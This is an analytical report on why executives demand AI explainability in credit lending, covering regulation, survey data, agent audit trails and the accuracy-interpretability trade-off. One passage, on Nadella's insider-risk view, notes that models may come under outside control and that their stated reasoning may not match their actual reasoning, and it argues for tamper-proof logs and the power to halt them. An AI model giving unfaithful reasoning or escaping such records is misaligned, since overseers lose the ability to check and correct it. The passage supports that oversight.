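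Other parts of the Act did take effect in August. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that transparency duties now cover AI products that talk to users or generate text, images, audio or video, whether or not they are high-risk. Under these disclosure duties, a bank must tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, but this does not explain to a customer why the bank refused a loan.

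For now, European applicants can rely more safely on the GDPR, which the European Union's new regulation leaves largely unchanged. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It lets people contest such decisions and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so having a loan officer sign off does not always exempt a bank from the rule.

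In February 2025 the court considered what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand how the company used the data, so a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might show how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

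American law requires a simpler explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application has to give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can say that the applicant's debts are too high for their income, but not just that their score was too low. It does not have to explain how much the debts lowered the score. The reasons must match the factors the lender used. If the lender takes them from a post-hoc method such as SHAP and the method is wrong, the refusal letter could break the law even if the decision was sound.

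Guidance that federal regulators issued in 2011 shaped how US banks document their models internally. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its main assumptions. Validators can use this documentation to challenge a model's developers, but it does not help applicants whom the bank turns down.

South Korea's law combines the two kinds of duty. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that screen loan applications. Companies have to plan how they will explain a system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it. They also have to keep records of their safety measures. The explanation duty applies only as far as technically feasible, which leaves some room for models that nobody can fully explain. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

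All of these rules require the bank to be able to produce an explanation or a record when someone asks, though none requires the chief risk officer to examine a model in person. This gives executives a good reason to want explainability, and that reason may have little to do with trust or better decisions.

### Are companies moving from compliance to value?

McKinsey also asked organisations which rules influence their responsible AI decisions, and let them choose several.

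| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | not asked | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | not asked | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 17% | 12% |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the NIST framework are voluntary. Companies may adopt them to prepare for regulation, to satisfy business customers or because they find them useful, so a company that cites them is not necessarily acting out of legal duty.

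Respondents also seem to have interpreted "influence" loosely. The share citing the executive order rose slightly, even though President Trump had revoked the Biden-era order early in 2025. Some respondents may have had a newer order in mind.

McKinsey uses the declines in this table to argue that companies are moving from compliance towards value, but they are weak evidence for that, even ignoring the figures that rose. The OECD principles are not binding, so the decline in their figure is little evidence of a change in compliance. Even random samples of about 750 and 500 would give a margin of error of roughly four to six points on most of these changes. The GDPR's fall is therefore borderline, and the small gains for the AI Act and the executive order could easily be due to chance.

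Part of the drop in organisations reporting no influence may come from the answer options added in 2025, so the drop may be weaker evidence against McKinsey than it looks. A company that followed only the NIST framework would have had to choose "none" or "other" in 2024, but could choose NIST in 2025.

Other results from the same survey fit the protection view better. The share of respondents who considered regulatory compliance a relevant AI risk stayed at 63%, and the share working to reduce it rose from 50% to 53%. Over the same period, the share worried about their organisation's reputation fell from 45% to 37%. Compliance ranked below only cybersecurity and inaccuracy, and inaccuracy matters more to the argument about performance.

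The clearest change was in who runs responsible AI. Stanford HAI highlights dedicated AI governance roles, which had primary responsibility in 17% of organisations in 2025, up from 14%. Risk and compliance departments gained twice as much, rising from 13% to 19%. Risk and compliance, information security, legal, and internal audit and ethics teams were together in charge at 51% of organisations, up from 45%. Customer care was in charge at 1%. A company that saw responsible AI mainly as a way to win customers would probably not put its compliance department in charge, although that department can run a programme that the company also expects to make money.

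McKinsey's question cannot directly measure motives. A bank that tests its loan model purely to reduce bad debts still has to follow the GDPR, and would truthfully say that the GDPR influences its decisions. Another bank might stop mentioning the GDPR because compliance has become routine, while still doing everything the law requires and little more.

The AI Omnibus moved the deadline for the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, which may provide a better test of whether legal duties drive budgets. McKinsey collected its latest survey answers before the change became law. If legal duties do drive budgets, European lenders should now be delaying some of their spending on documentation and testing until closer to the new deadline, unless they expect that work to reduce bad loans.

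## Why managers want explainability without inspecting models

A third view of managers' motives is that they want explainability because they answer for results they did not produce. They cannot examine every system behind those results, so they need to know that somebody competent could explain each one on demand. A chief risk officer who has never opened a model may therefore still want it to be explainable, just as a finance director wants an invoice behind every payment without intending to read the invoices.

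The ability to explain a decision can be valuable even if almost nobody asks for an explanation. Suppose a bank decides 200,000 loan applications a year, and 200 of them lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or a question from the regulator. The bank cannot know in advance which 200 it will have to explain, so it has to be able to explain them all. Executives who say in surveys that explainability is important may have this ability in mind, even if they don't read any explanations themselves.

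### Scale, expertise and delegated responsibility

Lack of time is the simplest reason for not inspecting models. Imagine that the bank runs 150 models, from loan scoring to fraud detection, and that each needs a 10-hour review four times a year:

$$150 \times 4 \times 10 = 6{,}000\text{ hours}$$

A full-time working year is about 1,800 hours, so the reviews would take one person more than three years. An executive who set aside an hour a week could complete about five of the 600 in a year. If validators do the reviews and pass on only the 5% with serious problems, the executive has a manageable 30 cases a year to consider, but the validators then decide what counts as serious.

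Time alone would not be enough, because the results are hard to read. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an interview with a data scientist who did not know how to divide credit between inputs that affect each other. The loan model could have this problem with years in the current job and years at the current address, which tend to rise together. SHAP may split their influence between them, making each look minor on a chart. An executive could conclude that stability at work and at home hardly affects the score, even though the two inputs together affect it more than debt does. Few executives have the training to spot this, judging by EY's quiz on AI controls, in which chief risk officers answered correctly only 11% of the time.

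Even an executive who used to build models, at a bank with only one, would have a good reason to leave the inspection to others. Companies assign building, checking and approving a model to different people so that one person's mistake can be caught by another. If the executive also does the checking, nobody is left to challenge the result, and the validators may be less careful because their boss has already looked. But the executive is still accountable for the outcome, and so will want to be able to get an explanation of the work.

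Better testing software could save managers time, and training or technical hires could add expertise. If a lack of time and expertise is the only reason managers don't inspect models, they should inspect more of them as the tools improve. But they will keep relying on other people's explanations, even with better tools, if the main reason is that they delegate the responsibility. The surveys described so far do not include a question about which reason applies to executives.

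Managers need to look more closely when they use a model's output themselves. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives the example of internal reports and dashboards with AI-generated forecasts, which staff have to explain well enough for management to base decisions on them. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly While Managing Risk* (2026) surveyed 200 North American finance chiefs at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and 44% said their departments used AI for planning and budgeting. A finance chief with an AI forecast of next year's loan losses, like a loan officer with an odd score, has to decide whether to believe that particular number.

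### What reaches the manager of a loan model

For the loan-scoring system, the chief risk officer's assurance arrives in stages.

| Stage | Who does the work | What the chief risk officer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers | A global explanation and a summary of the model's purpose, data and known limits |
| Review | Independent validators | Test results and any objections the developers have not resolved |
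| Approval | The model's owner, such as the head of consumer lending | A signed decision, with conditions |
| Use | Monitoring staff | Regular reports on accuracy, drift and approval rates |
| Problems | Loan officers and complaints staff | Individual cases they could not settle |

Local explanations matter mainly at the last stage. If the applicant who scored 14% complains and the loan officer cannot resolve the complaint, the file that reaches the chief risk officer might show five points for high debts and four for a short credit history. So most of the individual explanations an executive sees will come from disputed cases, which are a poor guide to how the model usually behaves.

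Bhatt and colleagues describe how data scientists at financial organisations had to submit their models to internal risk and legal teams for review. A proper validation covers whether the model's design is sound, whether it continues to perform well, and how its past predictions compare with what happened. Financial institutions also wanted to change an input slightly and see how much the output changed. If an extra £100 of income cut an applicant's estimated risk from 14% to 8%, the reviewers would have reason to think the model unstable and send it back.

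Somebody shortens the material at each handover. The developers might write 80 pages about the loan model and the reviewers four pages about the developers' work, while the monitoring staff show only a green square on a dashboard. The reviewers might find the scores unreliable for self-employed applicants, who make up 4% of borrowers, and the summary might call this a minor limitation. That may be fair in an ordinary year. But if the bank then launches a loan for the self-employed, the chief risk officer may approve it without knowing that the model's scores are unreliable for the very customers it is meant for.

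PwC recommends three lines of defence, which give the executive more than one source of information about a model. Developers report as the first line, reviewers as the second and auditors as the third, so a problem that one group plays down may still reach the executive through another. In PwC's 2025 survey, 56% of executives said that first-line teams in IT, engineering, data and AI lead responsible AI at their companies. PwC welcomes this because it puts governance close to the people building the systems. Developers can usually explain a model best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad report. The executive can rely on this arrangement only if reviewers and auditors keep the power to stop a model.

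The 56% seems to conflict with McKinsey's trust survey, in which risk, security, legal, audit and ethics teams were in charge at 51% of organisations. Differences in the samples and the answer options may explain some of the conflict. PwC did not list information security separately, so a respondent whose security chief runs responsible AI may have chosen IT. That could be a large group. Equipment Finance Advisor's *North American CFOs Express Concerns About AI Governance, Risk Management* (2026) reports that in Deloitte's survey of finance chiefs, 33% said the chief information security officer owned AI governance, and 19% said they had the greatest responsibility themselves. Only 0.5%, or one respondent in 200, named the chief risk officer, although banks may well differ from other companies.

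### What managers ask for, compared with everyone else

The study by Bhatt and colleagues is dated, since the interviews took place before chatbots and agents spread through companies, but few studies have looked as closely at who uses explanations. The researchers held two sets of interviews. The first, led by the explainability software company Fiddler Labs, covered about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. In the second, the researchers asked about 30 people from some 20 organisations whether they used explanations, who read them and why. About a third of the second group were executives, half were scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

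Engineers were the main users of explanations. They looked at which inputs drove a prediction, compared those inputs with what they expected, and looked for faults in the model when the two disagreed. The researchers list eight of the uses they found. Engineers read the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each. Executives are not listed as readers in any of the eight, but they called for explainability, which they considered necessary to fulfil their organisations' published AI principles.

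No interviewee reported using global explanation methods in live systems, although executives would be more likely to want global explanations than local ones. The researchers had chosen to concentrate on local methods, which may have affected whom they interviewed and what they heard. The interviews support the claim that executives want explainability without using it, but provide less evidence of why. An executive who wants to honour a published principle may care about accountability or about the company's image.

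Two other works say what managers need but report no evidence from managers. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020), which drew on advice from staff at the British bank NatWest, says that business owners care whether a model fits the company's strategy and purpose, while risk analysts challenge the model before approving it. McKinsey's *Building AI trust*, which relies on data from 2024, says executives need "enough understanding and information about models to be accountable". It also lists five other groups: governance teams, who need to apply policies and laws, developers, business users, customers and regulators.

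McKinsey's description closely fits the argument from delegated responsibility, but it is a consultancy's advice about what executives should need. In survey figures from the same article, 40% of respondents in 2024 considered explainability a key risk of generative AI, while only 17% said they were working to reduce it. Some of the other respondents may have lacked suitable tools, but others probably did not care enough to spend money on the problem.

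In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) studied a planned AI assistant at REHAU, a German manufacturer of plastic edging for furniture. Operators there melt plastic and press it into shape, adjusting eight settings to keep the pressure right. The assistant would learn from past production and recommend settings, using rules with conditions such as "if the temperature is in this range". After a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, the researchers interviewed four employees about what each group of colleagues would want explained.

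| Group | What they would want |
|---|---|
| Operators | Two or three sentences about the current recommendation, on request |
| Team leaders | The same, plus graphs |
| Production managers | Dashboards of overall performance, causes of errors, and who was responsible for what |
| Process engineers | The whole model, with no more than about 15 to 20 rules |
| Data scientists | Formulas, statistical tests and details of the training data |

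The researchers concluded that production managers were unlikely to analyse individual decisions. Managers mostly wanted to know how well the assistant performed, and would ask for more information if it performed badly. One interviewee thought that managers cared more than team leaders did about having a transparent model, but that practical concerns would eventually outweigh this.

One would expect this behaviour from people who delegate, but the evidence is thin. The statements about production managers came from two people, a member of the data department and a former operator who had risen to plant management. Nobody had used the assistant yet, so all the answers were predictions. Managing by results may also be easier for a factory manager, whose machines produce measurable waste every hour, than for a banker, whose bad loans take years to fail.

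For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including senior executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system. Once a system met these, how easily people could understand it affected whether they trusted it, used it and could defend it. The need to defend a system best fits the argument from delegated responsibility, because managers have to defend decisions to boards, customers and supervisors. Only some of the 20 were executives, so the interviews cannot establish how managers in particular rank these needs.

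Evite and colleagues also draw on earlier research finding that business users in finance rarely need the full mechanics of a model. They need an explanation they can use in a note to a supervisor or an answer to a regulator. In the case of the refused applicant, two accurate sentences about debts and credit history would be more useful for this than a diagram of a neural network.

A company needs more than software to produce such answers reliably. Someh, Beath and Zutavern, in *Building an Artificial Intelligence Explanation Capability*, an older article from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), treat explanation as something a whole organisation has to learn. They divide the capability into four dimensions, which the loan model can illustrate:

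- Decision tracing would let the bank reconstruct how it reached a particular refusal.
- Bias remediation would let it find and correct unfair patterns in the scores.
- Boundary setting would determine which applications the model may decide and which go to a person.
- Value formulation would set out what the model is supposed to achieve for the bank.

According to Someh and colleagues, the four together help companies deal with opaque models, models that drift, systems that act mindlessly and the unproven nature of AI. Only decision tracing is explanation in the usual sense. If executives have all four in mind when they ask for explainability, much of what they want is control over where the company uses a model and evidence that the model is worth having. One of the three authors worked at AlixPartners, a consultancy that helps fund the MIT centre, so the article shares some of the surveys'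 commercial background.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) also describes explanation as teamwork. Staff need enough time to consider explanations, and often someone has to convey them to the people affected. This suits executives fairly well, because it is much easier to question a person than a chart. A chief risk officer can ask a validator about the self-employed applicants and notice if the answer is hesitant.

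### Logs, agents and insiders

AI agents make the executive's position harder. A bank might let an agent handle loan applications from start to finish, including reading the applicant's payslips, requesting a credit report, running the loan model and drafting the letter. If the agent misreads £30,000 as £3,000, the loan model will correctly calculate a high risk from the wrong income. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not reveal the mistake, so the bank needs a record of what the agent did.

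*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) combined ten interviews on the governance of AI agents with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The interviewees were less interested in how a model works inside than in what an agent did, which other agents it dealt with and what it had permission to do.

| Record | What it contains | What the manager could learn | What it would leave open |
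|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Inputs and outputs | The agent received a payslip and drafted a refusal | Where the mistake occurred |
| Decision trace | The agent's written reasoning and the tools it used | The agent entered £3,000 as the income | Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the decision |
| Context record | The user, the login method and the permissions in force | The agent had access to the applicant's file | Whether it should have had access |
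| Inventory and agent card | The agent's owner, purpose, connections and degree of autonomy | Who has to answer for the agent | How the agent behaves in practice |

Executives find the inventory most useful. One interviewee said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex". Employees without technical training can now build agents, and some companies have thousands. Reviewing 3,000 agents at the rate in the earlier example would take 120,000 hours a year, or about 67 full-time employees. An inventory at least lets the company identify the few agents that can spend money or change records.

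Explaining a model would not reveal problems with permissions. An agent often has the access rights of the employee who created it. A healthcare interviewee pointed out that someone with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access, letting the colleague obtain the records through it.

In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic blocks on agents that break company policy. The two figures are too close to rank. Executives rated each item separately, so they could call everything critical without choosing what to pay for. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, including the sort of inventory they recommend. The interviews are more informative than the percentages because they describe specific failures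 that people feared.

In Deloitte's survey of finance chiefs, conducted in May and June 2026, the top internal concern about AI was cost uncertainty or a lack of transparency, chosen by 46%. This mostly reflects unpredictable bills rather than demand for explainability, since many suppliers charge by use. More relevant is the 43% who said that insufficient visibility into AI tools or their use made governance difficult. These executives do not know which AI their companies are using, which is a more basic problem than lacking an explanation of a model. More executives, 51%, complained of a lack of governance authority. Even so, 96% were at least somewhat confident in their company's AI governance.

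Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models, which nobody can fully explain, like powerful insiders who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control even if they mean no harm. Companies already manage such people by checking identities, limiting access, recording activity and containing the damage any one person can do. For example, a bank can require a second signature on large transfers without knowing what its treasurer is thinking.

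Nadella holds that the company using a model remains responsible, whatever the supplier promises. The company should be able to reconstruct an outcome from human-readable, tamper-proof records, without relying on the model's own explanation. Nadella considers visible reasoning essential but too unreliable to use alone, because developers cannot yet ensure that a model's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning. Using one model to check another can help, but may leave the company with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes".

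The comparison with insiders is useful because it gives executives something to ask for when a full explanation is impossible. But it has limits, since a treasurer who misbehaves can lose a job or go to prison, and an agent may not have such personal reasons to behave. An agent can also repeat one mistake across thousands of applications before anyone reads the log. Microsoft sells AI and security products, so Nadella has a commercial interest in companies buying more of both. Still, the argument does not depend on trusting Microsoft or any other supplier.

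Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Many companies may be far from able to do this. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would take at least several working days to halt their use of AI if spending on it went over budget. They might stop a dangerous agent faster, but a finance chief whose company is that slow to halt spending should ask whether anyone could stop a faulty loan agent within an hour.

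### Telling assurance from reassurance

Executives who never inspect models may settle for paperwork. Bhatt and colleagues found some support for this concern. A research scientist told them that senior people had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and the researchers add that it sometimes became a checkbox. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that current explanations may create an illusion of accountability while the true reasons for decisions escape scrutiny. A bank could attach a SHAP chart to every refusal and report full coverage to the board without knowing whether the charts are right.

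Language models make convincing paperwork easier to produce. According to Evite and colleagues, some financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values and policy rules into plain sentences for customer-facing and compliance staff. These sentences can sound plausible without accurately describing how the model works. An executive who hasn't inspected the model would struggle to notice, because wrong explanations can be as fluent as correct ones.

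Model reviews provide real assurance only if they can produce bad news. If the loan model's reviewers have examined 150 models and never rejected or restricted one, either the developers are unusually good or the reviews are a formality. Reviewers should also be able to find fault without risking their bonuses, and the people or software checking a model should not depend on that model for their evidence. An executive can find out all of this without technical training.

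The bank can also test whether it can explain its models' decisions and whether those explanations are right. Once a year, an auditor could pick 30 past decisions at random for each model and give the model's owner two days to explain them. The auditor would then change the inputs named in each explanation. If an explanation attributes a decision to high debts, but lowering the debts to an average level hardly changes the score, somebody has to account for the discrepancy. At half an hour per decision, this would take 2,250 hours a year for all 150 models, much less than the 6,000 hours for full reviews.

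If the bank cannot properly explain 10% of a model's decisions, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

If the failures affect only 1% of decisions, the chance of catching one drops to about 26%, and the auditor would need to check roughly 300 decisions to raise it to 95%. Rare failures may also mostly affect one group, such as the self-employed, so the auditor should sample small groups separately. The chief risk officer can read the results in a few minutes, and should ask when such results last led anyone to change or withdraw a model.

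## The view that performance should come first

Some people think managers should check whether a model's predictions come true before they spend time auditing its explanations. A bank, for example, uses a loan model to tell people who will repay from people who won't. If the bank has tested the model on borrowers who weren't in its training data, keeps monitoring it, and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than loan officers do, the bank has good reason to use the model even if nobody can explain the scores.

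### Drugs, doctors and tested models

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that performance should come first in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although it is still uncertain why it helps. They use these drugs because patients get better. London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard, as Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed and send patients for tests they don't need.

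Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses someone for "unstable employment" may have formed an impression first and found the reason afterwards, and the bank may never have measured how often that officer is right.

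London defends accurate black boxes only where people understand causes poorly, and for tasks on which somebody has tested them. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument, in which AI models must meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. A bank that followed London's argument might approve a model for personal loans but refuse to use it for small-business loans until it had tested the model on those too.

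Buijsman discusses two related arguments that fill gaps in London's. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable system needs more than a good test score. A program that rates people's criminality from their faces might do well on a technical test, but experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan argues that companies can detect discrimination from a model's outcomes, without knowing how it works. The bank can compare approval and error rates for men and women, although this only protects groups that the bank thinks to compare.

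The strongest counterexample to this view is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

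London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under existing treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. That is true, but an accuracy test on past patients could not have exposed the danger, because the predictions were right for those patients. The same thing could happen at the bank if it gave free debt advice to customers who missed a payment, and most of them then repaid. A model trained on their records might treat a missed payment as a good sign, and approve new applicants who have missed payments but will never get the advice.

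### What companies worry about

Companies worry more about wrong outputs than about unexplained ones, according to the McKinsey data that Stanford HAI published in the AI Index 2026.

| Risk | Consider it relevant, 2024 | Consider it relevant, 2025 | Act on it, 2024 | Act on it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |

Inaccuracy was the most widely cited of the 15 risks in 2025, and explainability came eighth. Assuming that organisations act only on risks they consider relevant, about 96% of those that considered inaccuracy relevant were acting on it, compared with 64% for explainability.

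The 14-point rise for inaccuracy is too large to be chance, but the four-point fall for explainability could be. The figures therefore don't establish that companies are losing interest in explanations as they concentrate on performance.

Even if the fall is real, it may have little to do with explainability. Concern also fell by six points for privacy, six for intellectual property and four for fairness, so respondents may have become more focused on a few risks. McKinsey also added two answer options in 2025, including autonomous or unintended system actions, which 44% of respondents chose. In 2024, an executive who worried that nobody could explain an AI agent's actions might have chosen explainability because no other option was closer.

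In McKinsey's other 2024 survey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk of generative AI and 17% were working on it. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 results, which come from a different survey. Comparing the 17% with the 23% for 2025 would suggest progress, but the share fell from 26% to 23% in the survey that asked the question twice.

Language models probably explain some of the growing concern about inaccuracy, because their mistakes are easy to notice. Stanford HAI reports that 15 leading models added false information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries. On a benchmark of difficult factual questions, hallucination rates for 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The two scales are not comparable, but a bank that has tested a model on summaries shouldn't assume that it will answer customers' questions reliably. This supports London's argument that each use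 should be tested separately.

The survey does not show which risk companies would accept to reduce the other. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers often use explanations to catch errors, so a company that cares only about accuracy may still pay for explanation tools.

### Why the most accurate model may not earn the most

Some of a model's errors can cost far more than others. Suppose a bank is choosing between two models to decide 100,000 loan applications a year. Approving someone who defaults costs the bank $8,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it $500 in lost profit.

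| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans approved | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Good borrowers refused | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Total errors | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95.5% |
| Cost of errors | $10 million | $13.5 million |

Model B is more accurate but costs $3.5 million more. In fraud detection, the error that looks less expensive can do more harm. McKinsey notes that many financial companies struggle to understand why their systems flag a payment, and that false alarms can do real damage to the company and the customer.

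The bank will also find it hard to count the applicants it refused who would have repaid, because a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay. It mostly learns about its mistakes from people it approved. This is a serious problem for the performance-first view, which assumes that the bank can measure performance. To measure these errors, the bank could lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on many of them.

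A model can also become less accurate when conditions change. One trained while house prices were rising may misjudge borrowers once prices fall, and the bank might issue loans for a year or more before enough people default to reveal the problem. Monitoring would catch it eventually, but if the model were readable, someone could have seen how heavily it relied on house prices before they fell.

Finally, accuracy on past loans doesn't show whether loan officers will follow the model when it disagrees with them.

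### Do readable models make more mistakes?

Managers only have to choose between accuracy and explainability if explainable models are less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that they must be. She argues that complex models often do no better than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared columns such as income and debts.

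Rudin came to this view while helping to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. In the 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin calls the first attempt with a black box "a disaster" that recommended senseless repairs. Once the team switched to simple models, the power engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy improved. The cleaner data might also have improved a black box, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from using readable models. But the engineers found many of the faults because they could read the models.

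There is a statistical reason to expect similar results in lending. Whether someone repays depends partly on events that no application form can predict, such as illness or divorce. Because outcomes are so noisy, many models fit past loans about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin and colleagues have proved versions of this under general conditions, and Rudin names loan decisions as a case where it applies.

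A complicated model may also lose accuracy in use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, most forms will contain at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. Rudin adds that a company can sell a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules, so executives who buy a black box shouldn't assume that it is complex for the sake of accuracy.

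Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations do not remove the need to choose, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. A simpler model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misrepresents it the other 10%. Boris Babic and colleagues make a similar point about medicine in a *Science* paper, covered in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They argue that the black box still makes the decisions, whatever explanation is attached to it, and therefore oppose requiring explanations, whereas Rudin favors readable models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to both that even an approximate explanation can make a team of doctors and AI more accurate.

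François Candelon, Theodoros Evgeniou and David Martens tested models on nearly 100 datasets to see whether explainability reduces accuracy. On 70% of them, a company could use a more explainable model without sacrificing accuracy, according to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023). INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* lists pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy among the subjects. It also mentions an earlier loan-default model that ordinary customers could understand and that was just under 1% less accurate than its black-box equivalent.

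The academic study behind the 70% figure, co-written by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, is less favourable to readable models. The best black box beat the best readable model on 69% of the study's 90 datasets, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Most of the gaps were small, but a few were very large. These results fit the 70% claim only if the claim counts a small loss of accuracy as no loss, and INSEAD doesn't give a threshold. The results suggest that black boxes usually perform slightly better, which may or may not matter to the company.

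The choice of models could have shifted the result in either direction. The researchers limited readable models to seven elements, such as seven rules, because people can hold only about that many things in mind. That limit excluded more flexible readable models, such as additive models that give each input its own curve. The black boxes were mainly neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, and did not include gradient-boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient-boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tables of data, and IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes one version, XGBoost, as a standard choice for credit scoring.

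Researchers compared five kinds of additive model with six common machine learning models on twelve datasets and found the additive models competitive, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Additive models do worse when risk depends on combinations of inputs. If high debt raises risk mainly for self-employed people with short credit histories, separate curves for debt, employment and credit history cannot capture that pattern. A developer can add a term for the combination, but a model with dozens of such terms is no longer easy to read.

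Additive models can also be harder to interpret than they look. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, points out that different sets of curves can fit the same data. Inputs that rise together are a problem here, as they are for SHAP. One model may attribute the whole effect to a long job history and another to a long credit history, even though their scores are almost identical.

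*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 16 readable methods and 216 datasets. It compared these methods only with one another, so it cannot settle whether black boxes are more accurate. But it found no stable ranking of the methods for tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as predicting whether a borrower will default. A bank that finds one readable model inaccurate therefore cannot conclude that the others would also fail on its data. Trying several takes time, partly because methods that search for the simplest possible model can take much longer to train.

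*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof is nearly impossible, so the rule would exclude most black boxes. A weaker but practical rule would require a bank to test several interpretable models first and record the difference in accuracy, which its chief risk officer could then consider.

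### What half a point of accuracy is worth

Suppose the bank follows this rule. Its best opaque model gets 95% of 100,000 decisions right, and its best interpretable model gets 94.5%. The half-point gap means 500 more errors a year. If an error costs $2,000 on average, as it did for Model A, the annual price of a readable model is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.005 \times \$2{,}000 = \$1\text{ million}$$

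The bank should check that the accuracy gap is real before paying for interpretability. On a test set of 2,000 past loans, half a percentage point is only ten loans. The two models might disagree on 60 loans, with the opaque model right on 35 and the interpretable one right on 25. Chance could easily produce that split, so the bank would need a much larger test to know whether the interpretable model would really cost it $1 million.

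If the gap is real, the bank can estimate what it would get in return. All of these numbers are invented:

- Staff can answer disputes more quickly, saving $1,000 on each of 100 disputes a year, or $100,000.
- Reviewers are more likely to notice unlawful discrimination. If this cuts the yearly chance of a $30 million loss from 2% to 1%, it is worth $300,000.
- Developers can find faults by reading the model. Each error they prevent saves $2,000.

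The first two benefits total $400,000, so developers would have to prevent at least 300 errors a year, about 5% of the interpretable model's 5,500, to cover the remaining $600,000. They might find most of those 300 in one group of applicants. For example, if 4,000 applicants are self-employed and the model wrongly decides 20% of their cases, reducing that rate to 12.5% would prevent 300 errors.

The bank should count only benefits that it could not get from the opaque model. SHAP charts and tests on separate groups might also reveal the problem with self-employed applicants, in which case finding it should not count as a benefit of the readable model. However, some drawbacks of an opaque model are hard to measure in money. A lender that can only point to its algorithm will struggle to defend even a fair decision. According to INSEAD Knowledge, when Apple's credit card offered a woman's husband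 20 times her credit limit in 2019, company representatives reportedly told her, "It's just the algorithm."

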